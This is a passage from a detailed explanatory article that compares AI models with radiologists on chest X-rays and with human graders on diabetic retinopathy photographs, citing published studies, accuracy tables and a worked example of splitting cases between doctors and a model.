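Two months later, the same group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that the new model had scored 51%, against 45% for the trainees. The 45% is doubtful because the first paper gives the trainees 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages to 56% over the 50 cases. The same calculation for GPT-5 matches its published score of 30%. If the scores for each imaging type are right, Gemini 3.0 Pro had not yet overtaken the trainees. Either way, the best model score on these cases rose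 from 30% to 51% within a few months, so the 2026 results may also soon be outdated.

### From fixed labels to free text

A classifier such as CheXNet has one output for each finding on a fixed list and can't report anything else. A vision-language model combines an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which takes in those numbers along with a question and writes an answer. It can therefore respond to any question and name any disease.

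The encoder can learn from X-rays paired with their reports, so nobody has to turn the reports into labels first. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?*, compared several ways of doing this. In contrastive learning, one network turns each X-ray into a vector *x* and another turns each report into a vector *y*. Training makes *x* and *y* more alike when they belong to the same patient's examination and less alike when they don't. For *N* pairs, the loss for matching images to reports is

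L = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [exp(*t* *x*ᵢ·*y*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t* *x*ᵢ·*y*ⱼ)]

where *t* controls how strongly the loss favours the best match. The full loss also includes the reverse task of matching reports to images.

In captioning, the model learns to write the report itself. With *w*ₖ for the *k*th word, the loss is

L = −Σₖ log P(*w*ₖ | *w*₁ … *w*ₖ₋₁, image)

This loss can fall even when the model doesn't use the image. For example, a model can learn from the reports alone that "normal" often follows "heart size is". Still, Musinguzi and colleagues found that training on whole images worked better with captioning than with contrastive learning for most tasks.

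The same problem affects tests that use questions. If the right answer to most questions about effusion is yes, a model that has learned to answer yes to them will score well without using the X-rays.

### Changing the image and keeping the question

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the image by changing the X-ray while keeping the question the same. They tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Most asked whether an X-ray from MIMIC-CXR showed a particular finding, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report matched the image. Two of the systems were language models that received only the question, and another was a simple classifier that received only the image.

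The researchers replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. In one swap, the new X-ray had the same label for the finding in question, so a correct answer should have stayed the same, and in the other it had the opposite label, so a correct answer should have changed. The table shows how many of each system's correct answers changed. The last column gives balanced accuracy on only the questions that require the image. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

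| System | Input | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Image and question | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | Image and question | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Image and question | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | Image and question | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med | Image and question | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
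| MedGemma, text version | Question only | 0% | 0% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Question only | 0% | 0% | 43.3% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image only | 17.7% | 59.5% | 66.0% |

Subtracting the first percentage from the second shows how closely a system's answers follow the label. The difference for Qwen3-VL is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points. It would be zero for a system that guessed or used only the question. Three of the five vision-language models clearly used the image, but about half the time they kept their original answer after the opposite-label swap had made it wrong. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers almost as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question.

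The team also replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat. Gemma 4 usually replied that it could not answer "because there is no chest", while Mistral Small 4 kept 87% of its correct answers.

Much of this doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. The text version of MedGemma got 55.3% of all the questions right without seeing an image, more than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) or Mistral Small 4 (46.6%). On 452 questions, the finding was always present, so the correct answer was always yes. The text version scored 91.8% on these because it said yes to nearly every question about a finding. On questions that required the image and that both models answered, Gemma 4 scored 10.4 points higher than the text version. The simple classifier did better than all five vision-language models.

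A swap changes more than the finding, since the new patient may also have a pacemaker or a chest drain, and a model's answer could depend on that. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore covered the part of the image that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers of the three models that used the image, whereas covering an equal area elsewhere changed 3% to 15%. The models seem to use the marked areas, though many of their correct answers stayed the same when those areas were covered. That isn't necessarily a fault, because two radiologists who read the covered images also kept most of their correct answers; one changed 38% and the other 13%. One of them also judged that only half of the marked areas covered the main site of the finding.

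How much the models used the image also depended on the question. After the opposite-label swap, the four systems that used the image, including the classifier, changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation. On atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. The models' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had used the marked area or answered correctly. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 94% in correct answers that did not depend on the marked area and 82% in those that did. The systems whose confidence could be measured averaged between 81% and 98% confidence in their wrong answers.

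### Radiologists and models on the same questions

Two radiologists with eight and ten years' experience then answered the same kind of question for 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without. They were right on 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems were right on 50.0% to 73.0%. Most of the difference came from false alarms. The four systems that used the image detected 73% to 95% of the findings, and the radiologists detected 86% and 90%. But these four systems reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the patients without it, compared with 14% and 26% for the radiologists. The commercial tools in the Danish hospitals had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

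The radiologists agreed with each other on 81% of the X-rays, so some of their apparent errors may reflect doubtful cases or labels. That uncertainty is unlikely to explain why they scored at least 9 points higher than every AI system.

A second set of 80 X-rays shows how a comparison with radiologists can easily mislead. Lotfinia and colleagues chose these cases based on how four of the models had answered, and the finding was present in every one. LLaVA-Med, which always says yes, therefore scored 100%. The text version of MedGemma scored 84%, and three radiologists scored 59%, 74% and 81%.

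All eight systems in the study had open weights, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models would do. When Restrepo and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only the image, both did better than chance, so they do get some information from the X-ray, even if misleading text can override it.

Some evidence favours the models. On ReXVQA, a 2025 benchmark of chest X-ray questions, a medical vision-language model outscored radiology residents. Residents are still in training, and Lotfinia and colleagues' results give reason to ask how well a model would do on such questions without the images. But a model that uses the images could also beat a resident, particularly on common findings. *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level* (Gillette, Lu and Heston, 2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT with an X-ray add-on had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 99% for pneumonia.

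### Diseases and patients that models miss

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Shreya Ajay Kale and Angad Bajwa tested five open models on 6,048 questions about ChestX-ray14 images, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each of seven findings. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, while MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu 67%. MedVLM-R1 answered "no" to almost every question.

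The two failing models gave fluent reasons for their answers. Qwen2.5-VL described the gap between lung and chest wall that a pneumothorax would produce, then wrote that the image did not show it. Nothing in that explanation would alert a doctor to the error.

Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple explanations:

- Rewording the question in three other ways left Qwen2.5-VL at zero. When HuatuoGPT-Vision had to answer in one word, it detected 79% of nodules but only 6% of pneumothoraces.
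- Qwen2.5-VL missed all of a sample of 100 pneumothoraces at full resolution as well as at reduced resolution.
- A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found only 4%.
- On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, both models again found none of 432, even among the 144 largest.

Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision both started from the same Qwen2.5-VL model and received further training on medical data, so medical training on this base model fixes the problem only in some cases.

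The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict pneumothorax from the internal activations that each model uses to produce its answer. On the dataset with outlines, the classifier's AUC was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, compared with 0.85 for Lingshu and 0.89 for MedGemma. The models that always answered no had therefore still extracted some information about the disease from the image.

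A fix at the output seems unlikely to be enough, although Kale and Bajwa suggest it might be. On ChestX-ray14, the AUCs for the two failing models were only 0.55 and 0.61, and some of that signal may have come from chest drains. In a small group of patients without drains, the AUCs fell below 0.5. Ranking the images by the probability each model gives to "yes" also produces AUCs of just 0.59 and 0.64. A lower threshold would catch some pneumothoraces, but it would also cause many false alarms.

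Well-known chatbots have had trouble with pneumothorax too. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays and found high specificity but low sensitivity. *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* tested models on emergency patients with chest pain or shortness of breath. GPT-4o was right for 69.6% of patients over 12 and 20.8% of younger children, and Claude 3.5 was right for 64.9% and 12.5%. These models are now old, and newer ones may have improved.

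Gillette and colleagues at Washington State University and the University of Washington also used children's X-rays in their test. They asked four chatbots whether each of 44 images from the Guangzhou collection showed bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or a normal chest. They showed each chatbot every image twice and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times.

| Chatbot | Right both times |
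|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 27% |
| Grok 3 | 23% |
| Average | 31% |

The researchers stopped after about a third of the planned images because the average accuracy was so close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The University of Washington's *AI fails to reliably detect pediatric pneumonia on X-ray* quotes Heston as calling the results "no better than a coin flip", but a coin flip would be right 50% of the time, not 33%.

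Someone who guessed, but repeated their own answer only 60% of the time, as the chatbots did, would be right both times on about 20% of the images. This is the right baseline, rather than either of those figures, because a guesser has to be right twice to score. The chatbots therefore probably did somewhat better than chance, but far too badly to be useful. They recognised only 16% of the normal X-rays.

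No radiologists took part, but Gillette and colleagues cite an earlier study of four radiologists reading children's X-rays. They recognised 81% to 95% of normal images, 49% to 71% of bacterial pneumonias and only 15% to 21% of viral ones. The chatbots got 54% of the viral cases right, but they must often have called the other images viral too. The radiologists were far better than the chatbots at recognising normal chests, which is much easier than telling the two kinds of pneumonia apart.

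### Written reports

Radiologists normally write a report, so the most realistic comparison is between whole reports, but this is also the hardest to score. According to *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, researchers have mostly used automatic measures, such as how similar an AI report is in meaning to the radiologist's, or whether software extracts the same findings from both. The radiologist's report is the reference standard for these measures.

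In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), Tanno, Barrett and colleagues at Google trained the general vision-language model Flamingo further on X-rays and reports to make a specialised version called Flamingo-CXR. Sixteen radiologists in India compared its reports with the originals for 304 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 250 from a group of Indian hospitals. Two of them judged each case, without knowing which report came from the model.

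The radiologists rated the AI report as equal or better 43% of the time on the American cases and 60% of the time on the Indian ones. The paper's summary gives more than 60% for both because it counts every case in which at least one of the two judges gave that rating. This rule is generous, because if each judge independently gave that rating 43% of the time, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.57² = 68% of cases. *ChestX-Transcribe* gives different figures for the same system, 56.1% for intensive-care patients and 77.7% for the others, perhaps from a later version of the study.

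The AI did better on normal X-rays, where at least one judge found its report as good as or better than the radiologist's in 90% of cases. For abnormal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, both judges preferred the radiologist's report in 38% of cases.

The judges also marked errors in each report separately and noted which could affect the patient's care. These are the average numbers per report:

| X-rays | All errors, AI | All errors, radiologist | Serious errors, AI | Serious errors, radiologist |
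|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, normal | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| India, abnormal | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| MIMIC-CXR, abnormal | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The AI made fewer errors than the radiologists in India, but about three times as many as the radiologists on the abnormal American X-rays. The patients differed between the two countries, and Tanno and colleagues point out that the American reports are harder to imitate because they are more detailed and follow templates less.

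Wrong findings were the most common error for both the AI and the radiologists. The AI also tended to put findings in the wrong place, while radiologists tended to misjudge severity. The AI missed mild effusions and miscounted pacemaker leads. In one case, the radiologist reported an enlarged heart that the AI had correctly described as borderline. In another, the radiologist mistook fluid for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lung.

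Flamingo-CXR did worse on findings that were rare in its training data. In a separate comparison on the Indian X-rays, it agreed with a panel on enlarged hearts and effusions about as well as two radiologists did, or better. It did worse than both radiologists on pulmonary oedema, which appeared in only 0.19% of the training images.

The original radiologists also had more information than Flamingo-CXR. They knew the patients' histories, had earlier scans and saw the X-rays at about four times the resolution. But some of this information could count against them, because the judges saw only a single frontal image. If a radiologist had written that an effusion was smaller than on the previous X-ray, the judges could not confirm it and might mark it as an error, even though such comparisons make a report more useful.

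Other comparisons of reports have also had mixed results. Tanno and colleagues describe a study of emergency X-rays in which AI reports were, on average, slightly worse than those of the hospital's own radiologists but better than those of radiologists working remotely.

In the Flamingo-CXR study, the AI and the radiologists usually made serious errors on different X-rays. Among cases where at least one report had a serious error, only one report did in 73% of the American set (MIMIC-CXR) and 79% of the Indian set. The radiologist made the error in 17% of those cases in the American set and 40% in the Indian set. Some of this pattern comes from disagreement among the judges, who often assessed the same report differently. The rest is room for improvement if the AI and radiologists could correct each other's errors, and radiologists preferred the AI reports more often after a colleague had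 edited them.

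## Does the comparison come out the same way for diabetic retinopathy?

Models have done at least as well on retinal photographs as on chest X-rays. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that checks patients for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor looking at the photograph. But the performance of commercial products varies as widely as it does on X-rays, and in one large test a product missed about a quarter of the most advanced cases. Some of the causes of failure differ from those on X-rays.

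### One photograph and a narrow question

Graders usually sort retinal photographs into the five grades of the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The earliest sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot, and a single one is enough for a grade of mild. Bleeds in the retina raise the grade, and in proliferative disease fragile new vessels grow. Graders also look for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A flat photograph does not show the swelling, so they infer it from hard exudates, the yellowish deposits left by leaking vessels.

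Most studies reduce all this to whether the patient has referable disease. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, define it as moderate or worse retinopathy, macular oedema, or both, because guidelines recommend closer follow-up from that point. Health services use different thresholds for referral, so sensitivities from different countries are not directly comparable.

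Grading diabetic retinopathy suits a model well. The grade depends on what is visible in the photograph, and the cameras and angle of view are fairly standard. The label is the grade itself, not something that software has extracted from a report. People with diabetes have their eyes photographed every year or two, which produces enormous numbers of graded images. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports that England's national programme has to grade more than 12 million images a year, with up to three people grading each patient's images.

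### Google's 2016 study

Gulshan and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained a convolutional network on 128,175 photographs from EyePACS, a US screening network, and three Indian eye hospitals. They paid 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees to grade the images, and each image received three to seven grades.

They tested the network on 9,963 images from other EyePACS patients and on Messidor-2, a public set of 1,748 images from three French hospitals. Eight ophthalmologists graded the first set and seven the second, and the majority vote was the reference standard. The AUC was 0.991 on the first set and 0.990 on the second. The team had chosen two operating points beforehand, one to match the specificity of ophthalmologists and a more sensitive one for screening:

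| Test set | Operating point | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS | High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 | High specificity | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 | High sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% |

In the EyePACS set, the ophthalmologists' published agreement figures averaged 77.7% on images that the majority called referable and 97.4% on the rest. If these are the shares of doctors who voted with the majority, the average ophthalmologist had a sensitivity of about 78% and a specificity of about 97%. On that reading, the network at its stricter setting found more disease than the average ophthalmologist, with slightly fewer false alarms, even though each doctor's own vote helped to set the standard. But a majority vote probably favours a network trained on many doctors' grades, as it does with X-rays.

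The retinopathy model's performance stopped improving at about 60,000 training images, about 17,000 of which showed referable disease. The large chest X-ray collections have far fewer examples of rare findings such as hernia.

These results apply only to photographs of good quality. The ophthalmologists judged 1,158 of the EyePACS images, about 12%, not fully gradable, and Gulshan and colleagues left them out of the main test. In a second test, the network also had to refer patients whose images were unreadable, as it would need to in a screening programme. Its specificity at the high-sensitivity setting fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

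### When specialists argue out their disagreements

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, replaced the majority vote with adjudication. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 new photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. On the 1,813 fully gradable images, the scores for moderate or worse retinopathy were:

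| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist alone | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority vote of the retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each of three other ophthalmologists alone | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority vote of those ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Model | 97.1% | 92.3% |

Working alone, the specialists missed 18% to 26% of the cases they later recognised together. Their majority vote still missed 25 of 210 cases, including 22 graded as completely healthy. If a study used that vote as its standard, a model that found these 25 cases would be counted as making 25 false positives.

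One specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm. Another 39 turned on whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and 30 on whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a bleed, which can decide whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. The specialists had also agreed on sharper boundaries between grades during their discussions, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than in everyday practice. The ophthalmologists had not been given these boundaries, which explains some of their "errors".

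The model's extra sensitivity came with 123 false alarms, compared with roughly 11 to 40 for each doctor. In 75 of the 123, the patient had mild retinopathy, just below the severity that counted as a positive case. Krause and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for the model, and they describe it as about level with individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists across all thresholds.

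Adjudication also changed the ranking of models. The team rebuilt the 2016 network and compared it with newer versions on the same photographs:

| Model | AUC against the specialists' vote | AUC against their consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| 2016 design, larger images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Improved model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The stricter standard lowered the scores of the two older versions and left the improved model's unchanged. Larger images helped a good deal, because a microaneurysm may cover less than one pixel in a photograph 299 pixels across, but about seven in one 779 pixels across. The improved model was trained on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, and the team used adjudicated grades for only 3,737 more, to choose its settings. Krause and colleagues credit this small set with much of the improvement, which is plausible. But the model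 also had many more training images and a newer design, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore. For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. After four hours of training, existing staff took two photographs of each eye. The software immediately flagged photographs whose quality was too poor, and otherwise reported whether the patient had macular oedema or more than mild retinopathy.

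A reading centre in Wisconsin set the reference standard from much better images. Certified photographers took stereo pairs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section.

Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them, including all 16 with proliferative retinopathy. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the team had discussed with the FDA.

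Almost identical software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. The experts in that test had set the standard from the same flat photographs that the software received, so missing disease outside the frame, or swelling without exudates, could not lower its measured sensitivity. Abràmoff and colleagues also attribute the drop from 97% to less skilled photographers and less selected patients.

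The software returned no result for 33 (4%) of the 852 people whom the reading centre had graded, because their photographs were too poor. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease. If a clinic refers everyone without a result, the system's sensitivity is 88% (183 of 208) and its specificity is 86% (556 of 644). If the clinic sends them home instead, sensitivity falls below the target, to 83%.

The trial did not test doctors alongside the software. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined the eye directly and found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by a similar standard. The software found 87%, but in different patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), describes three trials of another company's system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

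### Seven algorithms and 23,724 veterans

Most published tests examine one product on images that suit it. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms on every photograph, whatever its quality, from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. The veterans' health service refers patients with any retinopathy or with unreadable photographs. Judged against the service's original grades, the algorithms had sensitivities from 51% to 86% and specificities from 60% to 84%.

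The original grades contain errors, so specialists regraded 735 visits, and another specialist settled their disagreements. Against this standard, the service's graders (optometrists and ophthalmologists) had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Six of the seven algorithms were significantly worse on at least one measure. Two of those six had a higher sensitivity, 92.7%, but raised more false alarms, and one had a higher specificity, 90.0%.

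The human graders did better on serious disease. They referred every patient with moderate or worse retinopathy whose photographs were readable, while three algorithms missed significantly more of these patients. The worst of the three found 74.4% of proliferative cases (consistent with 32 of 43), and proliferative retinopathy can cause blindness if untreated. Lee and colleagues promised the companies anonymity, so hospitals can't look up which product this was.

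The algorithms may have missed less disease than some of the low sensitivities in the full data suggest. Of the 8,465 visits counted as positive, 3,861 were positive only because a human had called the photographs unreadable. A negative result for one of these visits counted as a miss, even if the algorithm had read a dim image correctly.

A positive result was right 42% to 63% of the time in Seattle and 25% to 39% of the time in Atlanta, and unreadable images also explain most of this difference. Retinopathy was about equally common in the two cities, appearing in 13.7% of Seattle visits and 12.3% of Atlanta visits. Lee and colleagues suggest that disease was more common in Seattle, but the shares they give, 30% and 15%, include unreadable photographs. Atlanta routinely used drops to widen patients' pupils and retook poor photographs. Only 2.5% of its visits ended with unreadable images,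 compared with 16.2% in Seattle.

### Eight products in London

Rudnicka and colleagues persuaded eight companies to let them publish named results. They ran the companies' products on about 1.2 million photographs from a screening programme in north-east London, taken at more than 200,000 appointments in 2021 and 2022. The reference standard was the programme's final human grade. In England, referable disease means roughly moderate-to-severe or proliferative retinopathy, or any sign of disease at the macula.

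| Product | Referable disease flagged | Other patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% |

Different thresholds cannot fully explain the differences between these systems, because EyeArt found more disease than Eyecheckup AI with fewer false alarms, and MONA outperformed Retmarker on both measures.

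The programme expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. Remidio's is the only product in the table that meets both. But Rudnicka and colleagues want to use the software only to remove healthy patients from the graders' queue, so a false alarm would take a few minutes of a grader's time rather than lead to a hospital visit. On their figures, the products would have spared graders 26% to 77% of the appointments.

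For advanced disease, the study concludes that the products did as well as or better than the programme's primary graders, who look at the images first. The products flagged 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative cases, while primary graders called 95.8% of them referable. That comparison favours the software, which counts as right if it detects any retinopathy. Primary graders noticed some retinopathy in 98.4% of the proliferative cases, a higher share than five of the eight products did. The comparison also favours the graders in one way, because nine in ten of the patients they pass as healthy are never rechecked, so any disease they miss in those patients is counted as healthy in the reference standard.

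Human graders in this programme also see the patient's eye-chart results. Unlike most of the side information a radiologist has, these results fit into a simple rule. When Rudnicka and colleagues also flagged every patient whose vision was 6/12 or worse, the lowest sensitivity among the products rose from about 84% to 87%, but the smallest share of patients that any product sent to a human also rose, from 23% to 35%.

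Companies can decline to take part in such tests, and most do. Five of the 23 companies Lee and colleagues approached completed the study, as did eight of 25 in the London study. In a recent comparison on 689 people in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania, four of 26 systems met the criteria and had makers who agreed to open publication, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. The published ranges may therefore leave out some of the weakest products. The London results also come from a programme that widens every patient's pupils, which makes the task easier, judging by the Seattle results.

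In India, models have screened people outside eye hospitals. The review *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* lists two community studies, from 2018 and 2019, that found smartphone photographs effective for this screening. One used software that needs no internet connection. Almost all such research measures accuracy, and *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that few trials have followed patients to see whether the software protects their sight.

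### Dividing the photographs between doctors and a model

All these comparisons treat the model as reading either every photograph or none. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) asked which photographs the model should read. They argue that a model with fewer errors overall may still make more errors than doctors on some images, and that each image it reads frees a doctor's time for another.

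They write this as a problem of allocation. Let *g*(*x*) be the model's expected error on image *x*, and *f*(*x*, *k*) the doctors' expected error if *k* of them read it. The planner divides the images into a set *S* for the model and a set *T* for doctors, and chooses how many readings *kₓ* each image in *T* receives, so as to minimise

Σ(*x* in *S*) *g*(*x*) + Σ(*x* in *T*) *f*(*x*, *kₓ*)

while the total number of readings stays within a budget *B*. Using only doctors, or only the model, is a special case in which one of the two sets is empty.

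Nobody knows *f* and *g* for a new patient, so Raghu and colleagues trained programs to estimate them. Their diagnostic model was a network much like the one from 2016. As it processes a photograph, it produces a list of numbers that summarises the image. One small network learned to predict from this list whether doctors would disagree with one another, as a stand-in for the chance that a doctor errs. A second learned to predict whether the diagnostic model would disagree with the doctors. The difference between the two predictions is the triage score:

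triage score = predicted doctor error − predicted model error

The model reads the images with the highest scores. The doctors divide all their available readings among the remaining images and decide each one by majority vote.

#### An example with five photographs

Suppose there are five photographs and five doctor's readings to spend, and suppose the predictions are accurate. All the numbers here are invented.

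| Photograph | Doctor's error | Model's error | Triage score | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear and healthy | 2% | 0% | +2 | Model |
| 2. Small, faint bleeds | 40% | 10% | +30 | Model |
| 3. Obvious new vessels | 3% | 1% | +2 | Model |
| 4. Blurred by a cataract | 15% | 30% | −15 | Doctors |
| 5. Healthy, with dust on the lens | 10% | 19% | −9 | Doctors |

If one doctor reads each photograph, the average error is (2 + 40 + 3 + 15 + 10)/5 = 14%. If the model reads all five, it is (0 + 10 + 1 + 30 + 19)/5 = 12%, so a simple comparison would favour replacing the doctors. Giving each photograph to whichever reader has the lower error lowers the average to (0 + 10 + 1 + 15 + 10)/5 = 7.2%.

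Doctors now have five readings for two photographs. Photograph 4 is harder and gets three, and photograph 5 gets two. If the doctors err independently, the majority is wrong on photograph 4 with a probability of

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6.1%

With two readings, a patient is referred only if both doctors say so, and both mistake the dust for disease 0.1² = 1% of the time. The average error is then (0 + 10 + 1 + 6.1 + 1)/5 = 3.6%. In this example, about half of the improvement over the model alone comes from choosing the right reader and the rest from second opinions.

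The assumption that doctors make errors independently is roughly right on average, although they often make the same mistakes because a dust spot that misleads one may well mislead another. In the study by Krause and colleagues, each ophthalmologist missed about 24% of cases. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote of three would have missed about 15%, and it actually missed 16%.

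#### What Raghu and colleagues found

On retinal photographs with adjudicated grades, doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the model alone had one of about 4%. Dividing the images between the doctors and the model lowered the rate to about 3.5%, an improvement a third larger than full automation achieved.

Doctors were more likely than the model to be right on only about 5% of the images, and on about 10% of a second set, where a vote of doctors was the standard. The benefit therefore depends on finding those images. When Raghu and colleagues sorted the images by the true error rates, which no one would have in practice, performance improved much more. They conclude that better predictions of who will err might now help more than a slightly more accurate diagnostic model.

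A cruder score that requires no information about doctors also worked. The score is *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the model's probability of referable disease. It is largest when *m* is 0.5 and close to zero when *m* is near 0 or 1. Sending the cases with high scores to doctors did better than either the doctors or the model alone, though the gain was smaller than with the trained predictors.

The scores also identified photographs that the model could safely handle alone. It made no errors on the 35% of images about which it was most confident, or on the 44% with the highest triage scores. A health service that considers a machine's error ten times as bad as a doctor's might therefore still automate a large share of the work. The evidence is weaker on the second set of images, where the error-free share was about 24% with the simple score and 10% with the trained predictors, which ranked two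 of the model's mistakes near the top in one of three runs.

There are reasons to discount the half-point gain a little. Raghu and colleagues tried every possible division and reported the best, so a hospital that had to fix the division in advance would probably gain less. Their predictor of doctor error also learned from disagreement, and doctors can agree and be wrong. The 22 photographs that Krause's specialists had voted healthy and later regraded as moderate or worse disease would include some that such a predictor considers easy. And the doctors in this study did not read with the model's answer in front of them; the researchers combined grades that already existed. An appendix adds the model's grade as one more vote and reaches the same conclusion. (A rule that passes some cases to a human is a form of deferral, and researchers have trained similar rules on chest X-rays.)

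### Where human graders remain better

Poor photographs are the clearest case. A grader who cannot see the retina through a cataract sends the patient for an examination, but the London products sometimes gave these patients a negative result. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted unreadable photographs among the cases to be flagged, MONA's sensitivity fell from 84.2% to 75.2%, while EyeArt's fell only from 98.2% to 97.8%. The problem therefore comes from how some products handle image quality, and better software can largely avoid it. Cataracts and small pupils probably also explain why most products found less disease in patients over 75. Human graders also did worse with older patients, correctly referring 99% of patients under 30 with active proliferative retinopathy but 92% of those aged 75 or over.

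Other eye diseases are harder for the software to detect because it was not trained to find them. In the IDx-DR trial, the system flagged five of the 11 people who had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and 13 of the 26 who had possible signs of macular degeneration. It reports only on diabetic disease, and nothing suggests that it detected either condition. Gulshan and colleagues warn that their network has the same limitation and cannot replace a full eye examination. A human grader may notice other diseases in passing, but none of these studies measured how often that happens.

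Macular oedema also falls partly outside the comparison, because the human graders in the veterans' study assessed it separately but the seven algorithms did not. Photographs also limit how well either humans or software can detect it. In the IDx-DR trial, OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the Wisconsin experts had recognised it in only six of them from stereo photographs. The software flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps because of other damage in the same eyes.

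Information from outside the image matters less for retinal grading than for chest X-rays. A retinal grade by definition describes the photograph, and the only useful outside information in London was an eye-chart score. The cases are also simpler. The Danish tools did especially poorly on chest X-rays with several abnormalities, whereas three quarters of the veterans' visits showed no retinopathy.

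Limits in the data reduce accuracy in both fields. Algorithms that did well elsewhere were less accurate on photographs of undilated pupils in Seattle, much as pneumonia models lost accuracy at a new hospital. These weaknesses have been easier to fix for retinal photographs, by using larger images, more careful labels and eye drops to dilate the pupils.

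## How can one find the cases on which a radiologist beats the model?

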